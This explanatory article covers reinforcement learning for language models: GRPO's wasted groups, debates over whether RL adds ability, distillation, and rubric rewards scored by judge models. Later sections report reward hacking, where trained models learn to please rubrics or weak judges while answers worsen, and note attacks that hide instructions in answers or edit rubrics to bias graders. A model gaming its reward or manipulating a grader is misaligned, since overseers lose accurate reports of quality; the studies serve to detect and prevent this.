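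The older method, PPO, usually needs another network about as large as the model itself to predict from an unfinished answer how well it will turn out. This is difficult when the model may later retract what it has written. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, which saves the memory and computing the extra network would need.

The saving has a price. A group in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, teaches the model nothing about how to solve the question. If the model has a probability p of solving the question on each attempt, the chance of a wasted group is

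p^G + (1 − p)^G

With p at 0.1 and eight attempts, this is 0.1⁸ + 0.9⁸, or about 43%. With p at 0.5 it is under 1%.

| Chance of solving the question | Wasted groups of 8 | Wasted groups of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 99% | 98% |
| 1% or 99% | 92% | 85% |
| 10% or 90% | 43% | 19% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 0.003% |

Doubling the number of attempts helps with moderately hard questions but hardly at all with those the model solves once in a thousand tries.

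### Tasks at the edge of a model's ability

A set of tasks becomes less useful for training as the model improves. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same math problems 20 times. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%. After the fifth pass, its success on the training problems kept rising, but its score on new problems stayed at about 72%.

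Choosing the right tasks can matter more than having many. In *LIMR* (2025), researchers selected 1,389 of 8,523 problems by estimating how much each contributed to learning. Training on the selected problems worked at least as well as training on the full set.

This changes what an expert can usefully sell. A current model would learn nothing from the paediatrician's dose calculation, 12 × 15 / 24, because every attempt would succeed. She could make it harder by adding an earlier dose from a syrup of a different strength and a limit on the daily total, while keeping a single number as the answer. The lab can measure p by having the model try the question many times, so she wouldn't have to judge the difficulty exactly. Her answer would have to be right, though, because a mistake in the answer key rewards wrong attempts and penalizes correct ones.

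*DeepSeek-R1* concludes that better reasoning comes from hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computing power, rather than from large-scale human annotation. The hard questions can come from experts, but also from existing exams and from models that invent their own tasks.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

Since early 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning only brings out what a model learned in pretraining. If so, its success in mathematics may not carry over to fields with little published text.

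Gandhi and colleagues compared small Qwen and Llama models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32, since (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32. After identical reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Qwen already checked results, abandoned failing approaches, set intermediate goals and worked backwards from the target more often than Llama before this training.

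Llama caught up after the team fine-tuned it on traces that showed such habits, particularly abandoning failing approaches. With traces of the same length filled with meaningless tokens, it stayed at 30% to 35%, so it needed the habits, not just longer traces. Reinforcement learning can't strengthen what a model never does, so the habits had to come from elsewhere, in this case from traces written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

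Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that current reinforcement learning methods add no new reasoning ability. They gave models many attempts (k) at each problem and counted it as solved if at least one was right, a measure called pass@k. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, the probability that it succeeds at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

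Suppose a base model solves problem A in 20% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 11% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several model families, in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Base models could also solve nearly all the AIME problems that their trained versions could.

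Lucky guesses could distort such a test. Random guesses from 0 to 999 have a 64% chance of hitting an AIME answer at least once in 1,024 tries. The team therefore read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. For 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems that the base model had answered correctly, at least one correct answer came with sound reasoning. Results were similar on programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing.

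Chen and colleagues accept the measurements but dispute the conclusion. If a model solves a problem in just one of eight attempts, it is almost certain to solve it within 256, so further practice on that problem cannot improve pass@256. But that practice can make the model's answers less varied, which hurts its performance on other problems. The single-attempt score on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes over their training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

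Chen and colleagues found that training enabled the model to solve some problems the base model had failed 256 times, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. This worked because their set-up scores a wrong attempt as −1, which makes the model less likely to repeat it. GRPO scores each attempt relative to the others in its group, so the penalty would have cancelled out when every attempt failed.

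The dispute is partly about what counts as new. Suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and a model gets each right 60% of the time. The model will solve the problem about once in 27,000 attempts, so even 256 attempts will almost always fail. If practice on simpler problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it will solve the whole problem 36% of the time. The model can now solve a problem that was out of reach, although it has learned no new kind of step. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues from theory and experiments that reinforcement learning creates new abilities in this way. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) says it is unclear how far models can learn entirely new skills.

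The question is hard to settle with commercial models because nobody outside the labs knows exactly what data they were trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories. Pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning then improved the single-attempt score on such problems but not pass@128, the share of problems solved at least once in 128 attempts. On longer problems, it improved pass@128 by up to 42% when the training tasks had 11 to 14 operations, making them slightly harder than those in pretraining. Training on much easier or much harder tasks brought no such gain.

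They also tested whether the skill carries over to a new setting, such as from stories about zoos to stories about schools. The skill did not carry over when the new setting was absent from pretraining or made up only 0.1% of it. When very simple examples of the new setting made up 1% of pretraining, the skill carried over to problems with 20 operations. A field that is almost missing from public text may therefore need some written examples before practice can help.

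The number of examples needed is uncertain, because experiments with models of one size can't show whether it is fixed or grows with the total amount of training data. In this experiment, 1% of the total was 100 million tokens, which experts would write for $5 million at the assumed rate. If the number grows in proportion to the total, 1% of DeepSeek's 33 trillion tokens would cost $16.5 billion.

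*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review of the field, calls the debate unresolved but leans towards a similar compromise, in which reinforcement learning sharpens what a model can already do and may add new behaviour near the limit of its ability. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) adds evidence for the more sceptical view, reporting that training changed which answers models gave without reshaping how they internally represent errors in arithmetic.

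### A thousand traces from other models

Two projects in early 2025 seemed to show that a model needs only a few good examples of reasoning. In one, Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the model's AIME score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers added the word "Wait" each time the model was about to stop reasoning, which often made it recheck its work. In one example, it counted two r's in "raspberry" and then, after the "Wait", found all three.

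The team gathered 59,029 questions, including 182 from Stanford doctoral exams with handwritten solutions, and had Google's Gemini write a reasoning trace and a solution for each. They then selected 1,000 questions for quality, difficulty and variety. Choosing 1,000 at random, or by only one of these criteria, lowered the AIME score by around 30 points on average, while using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the chosen solutions to be correct. The team accepted this because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. For a later version, they replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

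In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) used 817 examples and reached 57.1% on the AIME. They started with tens of millions of problems and kept only those that strong reasoning models such as R1 often failed to solve. For the reasoning, they gathered official solutions where these existed and added others. Human work may therefore have played a larger part than in s1, but their results do not show whether it helped.

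Ye and colleagues believe that models can already reason after pretraining and that a few good demonstrations can bring this ability out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) draws the same conclusion from s1. The small number of examples supports this, as it did for LIMA, because 1,000 traces can hardly teach much mathematics. But the explanation depends on the model having been pretrained on a great deal of text about the subject. Ye and colleagues note that Meta used 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning alone in Llama 3, twice the whole training set of Llama 2. No other profession has a public record of worked problems on that scale.

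A thousand traces written by people would be affordable. At 6,000 tokens each, about the average length of R1's mathematical examples, they would cost $300,000. Neither team compared expert-written traces with model-written ones, so these projects don't show which would teach a model more.

### Distillation and the dispute over it

Fine-tuning on Gemini's traces is distillation, which requires enough of the stronger model's output but no access to its internals. DeepSeek trained six smaller Qwen and Llama models this way, using R1's 800,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues list an AIME score of 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter version, compared with 56.7% for their own model, so training on many more examples does seem to help.

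Distillation can also give a model abilities that reinforcement learning did not. Yue and colleagues found that a distilled 7-billion-parameter model beat its base model no matter how many attempts both were given, which suggests it had learned new ways of reasoning from R1. This weakens the case for human-written reasoning traces when a stronger model is available. But a leading lab has no stronger model to learn from, so it must get new abilities from its own training or from people.

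Labs also disagree about whether they may copy one another's models. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). One American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

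*DeepSeek-R1* states that the researchers did not deliberately add OpenAI's output to the final phase of their base model's pretraining, and that such text came from ordinary web pages. If copying works as well as DeepSeek's accusers believe, expert data is worth less to the lab that buys it, because once the lab sells access to its model, competitors can collect some of what the experts taught it by paying for the model's answers.

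### What a program can and cannot check

DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was hard to tell whether they were correct. Less than two years later, in November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and after independent checks Lean's community certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, mostly software tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026).

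Most professional work has no automatic checker like Lean. R1's training included 22,000 science questions, but only about 1,600 (7.3%) came from outside physics, chemistry and biology, and those included all the questions on health and medicine. The questions were multiple-choice, so a program could mark them. No program can check whether a reply calmed the father of the feverish boy, or whether it left out the one warning sign that mattered. The boy's recovery wouldn't show that the reply was good either, because most children with a fever get better whatever the chatbot writes.

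A contract's faults may not show until the parties end up in court years later, and two good lawyers may draft the same clause differently. Human preferences are similarly too subjective to reward as cleanly as a correct answer, according to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*.

DeepSeek used reward models to make R1 more helpful, but only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in its final stage. More training with them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance in programming contests fell. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, the researchers had people write example answers and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps. To train longer on these tasks, a lab needs a reward that is harder to exploit, and one way to get it is to have experts specify what a good answer must contain.

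## Rubrics that turn expert judgment into a training signal, 2025 to 2026

A paediatrician can tell a good reply to a worried father from a bad one, but she cannot read the millions of attempts a training run produces. Instead, she writes a rubric once, listing what a good reply must and must not contain, and a judge model applies it to every attempt.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), Scale AI recruited 182 lawyers and finance professionals to write 1,100 tasks. The company asked for questions that the experts or their clients would want answered, and discouraged exam questions. For each task, the expert wrote a rubric of 10 to 30 criteria and gave each a weight between −10 and +10. Positive weights mark things a good answer does, and negative weights mark faults, such as discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code.

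Each criterion had to test one thing, and most readers had to agree on whether an answer met it. It also had to include any fact needed to check it, so that the judge would not need to know the law. A second expert reviewed each task and rubric, and independent experts later accepted 93.9% of the criteria as valid.

By these rules, the rubric for the feverish boy needs revision. Its first criterion combined two requirements, advising against another dose yet and stating when the next one may be given. It also omitted the correct interval. The version below splits that criterion, adds criteria for two faults, and scores the two replies that the paediatrician compared earlier. The calm reply includes advice to wait but not how long.

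| The reply … | Weight | Calm reply | Alarming reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| says not to give another dose yet | +3 | yes | no |
| says to leave at least four hours between doses | +2 | no | no |
| names signs that call for urgent care | +5 | yes | no |
| asks about other medicines containing paracetamol | +4 | no | no |
| explains that a fever one hour after a dose is not in itself alarming | +3 | yes | no |
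| uses plain, calm language | +2 | yes | no |
| sends the family to hospital without asking how the boy is | −4 | no | yes |
| recommends another dose now | −7 | no | no |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that turns such marks into a reward between 0 and 1. Let w be a criterion's weight, and let s be 1 if the judge finds that the criterion holds and 0 if not. Then

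R = (sum of w × s over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − s) over negative criteria) / sum of all |w|

The weights here add up to 30 when the minus signs are ignored. The calm reply earns 13 points for what it contains and 11 for the faults it avoids, so its reward is 24/30, or 0.80. The alarming reply earns only the 7 points for not recommending another dose, so its reward is 7/30, or 0.23. An empty reply would get 11/30, or 0.37, because it contains neither fault.

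Giving the empty reply a positive score makes no difference to training. The formula is equivalent to adding up the weights of all the criteria that hold, then adding 11 and dividing by 30. The weights add up to 13 for the calm reply, −4 for the alarming one and 0 for the empty one, and the formula keeps that ranking. GRPO, the group comparison that DeepSeek used for R1, subtracts the group's average and divides by its spread, which cancels out the added 11 and the division by 30.

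### HealthBench and its judge

OpenAI published HealthBench, a widely used set of medical rubrics, in May 2025. *PRBench* reports that it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that 262 physicians were involved. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion covers one expectation, such as factual accuracy or telling the user when to seek urgent care, and carries positive or negative points. OpenAI built HealthBench as a test, but other researchers have since trained models on parts of it.

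The judge is OpenAI's GPT-4.1. To check it, OpenAI had physicians mark models' replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, which produced 60,896 verdicts. The physicians found the criterion met 77% of the time, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them just as often.

OpenAI used a measure called macro F1, which gives a low score to a judge that always says "met." It rates the judge separately on the "met" and "not met" cases, based on how many it finds and how often that verdict is right, and then averages the two ratings. Always answering "met" would score about 0.44, and a perfect judge would score 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. Its agreement with physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians.

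Akyürek and colleagues found something similar in law and finance. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two human experts scored 0.59 with each other, and OpenAI's small model o4-mini averaged 0.60 with the experts.

A model judge can therefore mark criteria about as consistently as a second expert. But both checks used answers from models that had not been trained on the judge's scores. If the judge wrongly gives an answer credit during reinforcement learning, the model being trained can learn to produce more answers like it.

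### Using the scores as rewards

In July 2025 Gunjal and colleagues tested rubrics as rewards on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 scientific ones. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, judged them. The researchers either calculated a weighted sum of the scores on the rubric's criteria or had the judge read the whole rubric and give the answer a single mark from 1 to 10.

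They compared these methods with three simpler rewards:

- a mark from 1 to 10 from a judge that saw only the question and the answer
- a mark from 1 to 10 from a judge that also saw a reference answer
- a score on a short list of general criteria, the same for every question

The single mark based on a rubric worked best. The model trained with it scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench and 7% higher on the hardest part of GPQA than the one trained with the unaided judge. The rubric-based mark did only slightly better than the judge with a reference answer. The general criteria did worse than question-specific rubrics because they missed what each question required.

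GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so some of the 31% gain may come from answers that fit its grading without being better. The gain on GPQA is more reliable because its multiple-choice questions have known answers.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini wrote the scientific ones, using reference answers from experts or stronger models. One question concerns a 65 kg man whose blood is dangerously acidic. The reference answer gives a total of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, with only about 150 recommended for the first four hours. The rubric awards five points for the formula and five for recommending about 150. If the reference answer were wrong, the rubric would reward the same mistake.

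Gunjal and colleagues used physicians' own criteria in a smaller experiment, with 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 for testing:

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| Marks from an unaided judge | 23.9% |
| Marks from a judge with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
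| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as those a model had derived from a reference answer, so a lab that already has good expert answers may not need experts to write the criteria too. How the lab uses an answer matters far more. Imitating experts' answers scored 20.4%, while turning reference answers into rubrics scored 35.9%. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly beat a judge given a reference answer, but the difference in this table is only 0.3 points.

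Experts' careful weighting of criteria may also matter less than *PRBench* implies. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the labels that ranked criteria by importance, the score rose from 37.2% to 38.8%. But a model wrote those rubrics, and a physician's weights might be better.

### A hundred graded examples

Writing a rubric for every question takes a lot of expert time. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) describe an approach that takes much less in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, train a model to reword a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents.

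Experts graded about 100 pairs of questions and rewordings and explained why each rewording worked or failed. The team condensed their explanations into four criteria that apply to every question. A rewording should keep the meaning of the question (weight 0.35), keep the important names and dates (0.25), add terms that narrow the search (0.25), and be a clean one-line query (0.15). A judge model gives each rewording 0, 1 or 2 points on each criterion. Before training, the team checked the judge's scores against expert grades it had held back.

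The reward combines this rubric score with an automatic one:

R = a × search score + (1 − a) × rubric score

The search score depends mainly on how many of the top results contain the answer and how high they rank. The team tried values of 0.85, 0.70 and 0.55 for a.

Graded scores like these reduce the number of wasted groups, in which all attempts get the same reward. The share of groups with differences to learn from was 6.5% with a pass-or-fail reward and about 44% with the combined reward. The search system also found better documents. Recall@3 in this table is the share of questions with the answer in one of the top three results.

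| Reward | Groups with a usable signal | Recall@3 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original question, not reworded) | – | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Search score only | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Search score and expert rubric (a = 0.85) | 44.6% | 74.0% |

The gain is about 2 percentage points over leaving users' questions alone. Bansal and colleagues emphasize the larger gain of up to 6 points over the pass-or-fail reward, but that reward produced a model whose rewordings were worse than the original questions. Most of the additional learning signal came from the search score, which needed no experts. The rubric added only about 3 percentage points to the share of usable groups, but it accounted for the whole improvement over the original questions. Two judge models not used in training also rated the final answers slightly higher when the reward included the rubric.

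The paper is about finance, but its experiments used a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and Natural Questions, a public set of general-knowledge questions. The search score relies on each question having a known answer, and a bank's internal documents would often have no such answer key. The team also did not test four criteria written by a model without the experts' explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain depended on experts.

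### When experts disagree

A rubric makes one expert's view the standard, but another expert may mark the same answer differently. In the data used to check HealthBench's automated judge, physicians disagreed on whether a reply met a criterion in 22.5% of cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so a few harsh or lenient markers were not the cause. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by just 0.06 percentage points.

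The choice of criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in disagreement, so the disagreement did not come mainly from a few badly written criteria, and dropping the most disputed ones would leave most of it. Physicians usually agreed about clearly good and clearly bad replies and disagreed about those in between.

Experts who write tasks can reduce disagreement by including the necessary facts. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant facts. If the father had not mentioned his son's weight, for example, one paediatrician might accept a reply that confirmed the dose and another might not. Real uncertainty in medical knowledge made no difference to the odds. But Borgohain and Mariathas calculate that missing information explains only about 3% of the total variation.

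Another possible remedy is to go back to asking experts which of two answers is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested both this method and rubrics with 51 practising lawyers. The study came from Stanford University, the data vendor Snorkel AI and the legal AI company Harvey. Snorkel recruited most of the lawyers, and Harvey supplied 30 tasks with rubrics. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions to write documents that were excellent, good or intermediate in such respects as precision and depth of analysis. The lawyers scored some of these documents with the rubrics and compared others in pairs.

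The pairwise choices closely matched the intended order of quality, with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The rubric scores reached only 0.150. Two documents of different quality got the same mark on a given rubric criterion about three-quarters of the time. A comparison took a median of 1.9 minutes and a rubric 4.7 minutes.

Individual verdicts differed much less than these averages suggest. The lawyers preferred the better document in 66.9% of comparisons, and the rubrics scored it higher in 54.2%, counting ties as half. The better documents were also usually longer. After making the weaker document the longer one in 300 comparisons, the researchers estimated that length accounted for about two-thirds of the lawyers' advantage over chance. If so, the lawyers would have been right only about 56% of the time based on other features.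 Comparing that figure with the rubrics' 54.2% is somewhat unfair to pairwise choice, because longer documents may also meet more criteria, and a legal analysis may be longer because it is more thorough.

The rubrics may also have measured qualities other than the ones the researchers varied. Yang, Chen and colleagues did not train a model on either kind of judgment, so their study can't show which would be the better reward. A rubric also records why an answer is good, unlike a bare preference. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that a judge that used a rubric to compare pairs of answers did as well on American law exams as one that used it to score each answer separately.

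### What the criteria leave out

Even if experts agree about every criterion, the list may omit something important. Mahmoud and colleagues, who also work at Scale AI, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with a fairly reliable judge. They then had three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, compare its answers from before and after training. The three models chose the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they were given the rubrics, but chose the original model's answers on 78.4% when they were not.

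On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. Their overall quality fell by 1.02. The answers had become much longer and contained more claims, including more false ones.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the cause is an imbalance in the rubrics. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that required the judge to check whether a statement was true or whether something unwanted was absent. Listing what a reply about fever should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. A model generated these rubrics, but HealthBench, which physicians wrote, has a similar imbalance, with 76.1% of the weight on content and 22.5% on errors and unwanted material.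 The link between this imbalance and the worse answers is only a correlation, as the team did not test it by training another model on better-balanced rubrics.

The evidence that more negative criteria would help is weak. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiment, leaving out the negative criteria didn't change the score. The researchers suggest that models are poor at predicting other models' mistakes, which often takes human intuition and expertise. If so, experts may add most by writing negative criteria, but the experiment did not test any written by experts.

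A weighted sum can also hide a serious error. Suppose a third reply to the father is calm, names the warning signs, asks about other medicines and explains the fever, but recommends another dose now. Under the rubric above it scores 18/30, or 0.60. The alarming reply, which would only lead to a trip to hospital, scores 0.23. *SoK* describes a similar result in a Polish study based on the exam for a public-procurement appeals board. A judge model with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written rulings 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors.

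In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by treating some criteria as essential. An answer that fails any of these gets zero reward, however well it meets the others. If "does not recommend another dose now" were essential, the third reply would get zero. The Chinese medical test *ClinConsensus* (2026) instead gives no credit to answers that meet fewer than 10 of their 30 criteria.

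Other remedies change the rubric or how it is scored. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes HealthBench Professional, a newer set of 525 cases based on clinicians' own questions that adjusts scores for length. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty criteria before training starts. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises and reweights criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while keeping the original requirements.

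Rubrics also have a theoretical limit. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) cite a proof that for any fixed, finite list of criteria, one can define a kind of quality that the list does not predict at all. They conclude that criteria must change with the task. The proof does not show that such cases are common. It is most relevant to a single list used for every task, like the general criteria that did poorly in Gunjal and colleagues' experiment.

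### When the judge is wrong

Judge models differ widely in reliability. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verdicts of several with the majority verdict of their three leading models. On medical criteria, the open model GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority 92.1% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 82.9%. On scientific criteria, GPT-4o-mini agreed only 75.8% of the time, and most of its errors were in giving undeserved credit.

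The team then trained models with each of these two judges and collected 53,447 cases in which the judge credited a criterion that all three leading models rejected. The errors fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion. The original first criterion for the feverish boy invites this error, since a judge might give the calm reply all five points for telling the father to wait, although it doesn't say for how long.
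- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the answer only implied. It might assume, for example, that a reply which mentions "warning signs" has named them.
- In 29.4%, the answer was on the right subject but did not make the required point, such as a reply that discusses paracetamol safety without asking about other medicines.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Requiring each criterion to test only one thing helps prevent the first group of errors, but not the other two.

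When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, its errors became more common as the model being trained learned from them. Early in medical training, 39% of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit were rejected by all three leading models. By the end, the share was 65%. With GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

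A better judge is therefore an effective remedy, but it costs more, and training needs a verdict on every attempt. Yu and colleagues at the Chinese company Huawei reduce the amount of judging by using a program to check any criterion that has a definite answer, such as a number or a time. A language model finds the relevant value in the attempt, and the program then compares it with the correct one. The system withholds the correct value from the model, which might otherwise copy it and credit an attempt that doesn't contain it.

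They tested these precautions on 1,000 deliberately faulty answers to questions about images. Some discussed the problem but never gave a final result, and others were designed to fool the judge.

| Set-up | Wrongly credited: no final answer | Wrongly credited: attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11.5% | 18.0% |
| Without the checking program | 15.1% | 21.2% |
| With the correct values visible | 15.7% | 22.4% |

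All three set-ups were about 95% accurate on ordinary answers, so testing only those would have missed the difference. The precautions helped only modestly, and almost one attack in five still succeeded. Across three sets of training data, models trained with the complete system scored an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on 15 tests than models rewarded only for correct final answers. Models wrote the rubrics, and the tasks were mostly about mathematics, charts and documents. A program could check the paediatrician's four-hour interval in this way, but not whether the reply was calm.

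Attackers can also target the judge directly. According to *SoK*, instructions hidden in an answer manipulated rubric-based graders in 56.9% of attacks on average. Chen, Han and colleagues describe an attack on the rubric itself, in which small, natural-looking edits reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen area by up to 27.9% without affecting its results on standard tests. Models trained on that judge's preferences acquired the bias, and correcting the rubric afterwards did not remove it. Labs that buy rubrics from outside vendors have reason to check them for such edits.

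### Learning the list instead of the job

Even without an attacker, a model tends to find the easiest way to satisfy a rubric. Many criteria, such as "well organised" or "uses clear language", recur from task to task. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary may meet the "well organised" criterion every time, whatever the summary contains. Researchers call this reward hacking. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), another study from Scale AI, measured its extent.

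Researchers trained Qwen models on medical and scientific rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Claude costs about 20 times as much to run as GPT-4o-mini, too much to use for every attempt. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the medical scores from both judges rose at first. Claude's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept climbing to 72%. In science, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

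The scores Claude gave fell while the other judge's rose. Even if Claude is a harsher marker, that would not explain the difference, because it would lower Claude's scores by a similar amount throughout. The model's answers also became more uniform late in training, as if they followed a template.

The researchers' remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies one criterion no longer earns points every time. All attempts at a question must be scored with the same reduced rubric to keep their scores comparable. Similar criteria can weaken the effect. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together only 12.5% of the time. A refined version therefore drops similar criteria as a group.

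Dropping about half the criteria raised Claude's average score over the last 200 training steps from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. The best score at any point in training rose much less, from 31.2% to 31.5% in medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% in science. Dropping criteria mainly slows the decline after the peak, so a lab would get much of the same benefit by stopping training at the peak.

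Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to find that moment without paying for a stronger judge. They periodically show the model the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the rubric. While that likelihood is rising, the model is still learning to meet the rubric without being shown it. In all four of their main training runs, the measure peaked within 100 steps of the three leading models' scores and correlated with them at 0.91 or higher. The training judge's score was highest at or near the end of every run, so it did not show that the answers had stopped improving.

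Both teams relied on other models for these stricter verdicts. On individual criteria, the three leading models that Mahmoud and colleagues used agree with medical and scientific experts about as well as the experts agree with one another, but nobody has shown that this holds for the overall quality of an answer. To find out whether its model gives better medical answers or only scores higher on the rubric, a lab still needs doctors to judge some of the answers without the rubric.

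## What expert data adds and what it costs, 2025 to 2026

A model can learn to satisfy its training rubrics without getting better at the job, so tests that other people wrote are better evidence that expert-made data improved it. In 2026, Surge AI published two experiments that used such tests. Its own researchers ran both, and the company sells the kind of data they tested.

### A thousand prompts with many requirements

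Requests at work often come with a long list of conditions. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (Mehta, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training a small model on expert-written prompts makes it better at meeting them.

Surge AI's experts wrote 1,000 training prompts, of which 39% concern business writing and 22% scheduling. Some conditions in the prompts apply only in certain cases, and others are unstated. Each prompt has a rubric of 10 to 40 criteria, with a median of 19. Experts drafted each prompt with a reference answer, which guided the rubric. A second expert reviewed the result, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

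The experts had to work out what a user wanted before they wrote any criteria. In one example, a user fluently summarises a Spanish article on economics and asks for help improving their Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward a list of beginner's vocabulary, and training on it would teach the model to offer one.

The writers also tested each criterion on a judge model. The writer marked the reference answer by hand and checked that the judge gave the same verdict, then changed the answer so that the correct verdict flipped and checked that the judge's verdict flipped too. One criterion required a poem to avoid alliteration, and the judge flagged the words "his heart". The writer fixed this by defining alliteration more precisely.

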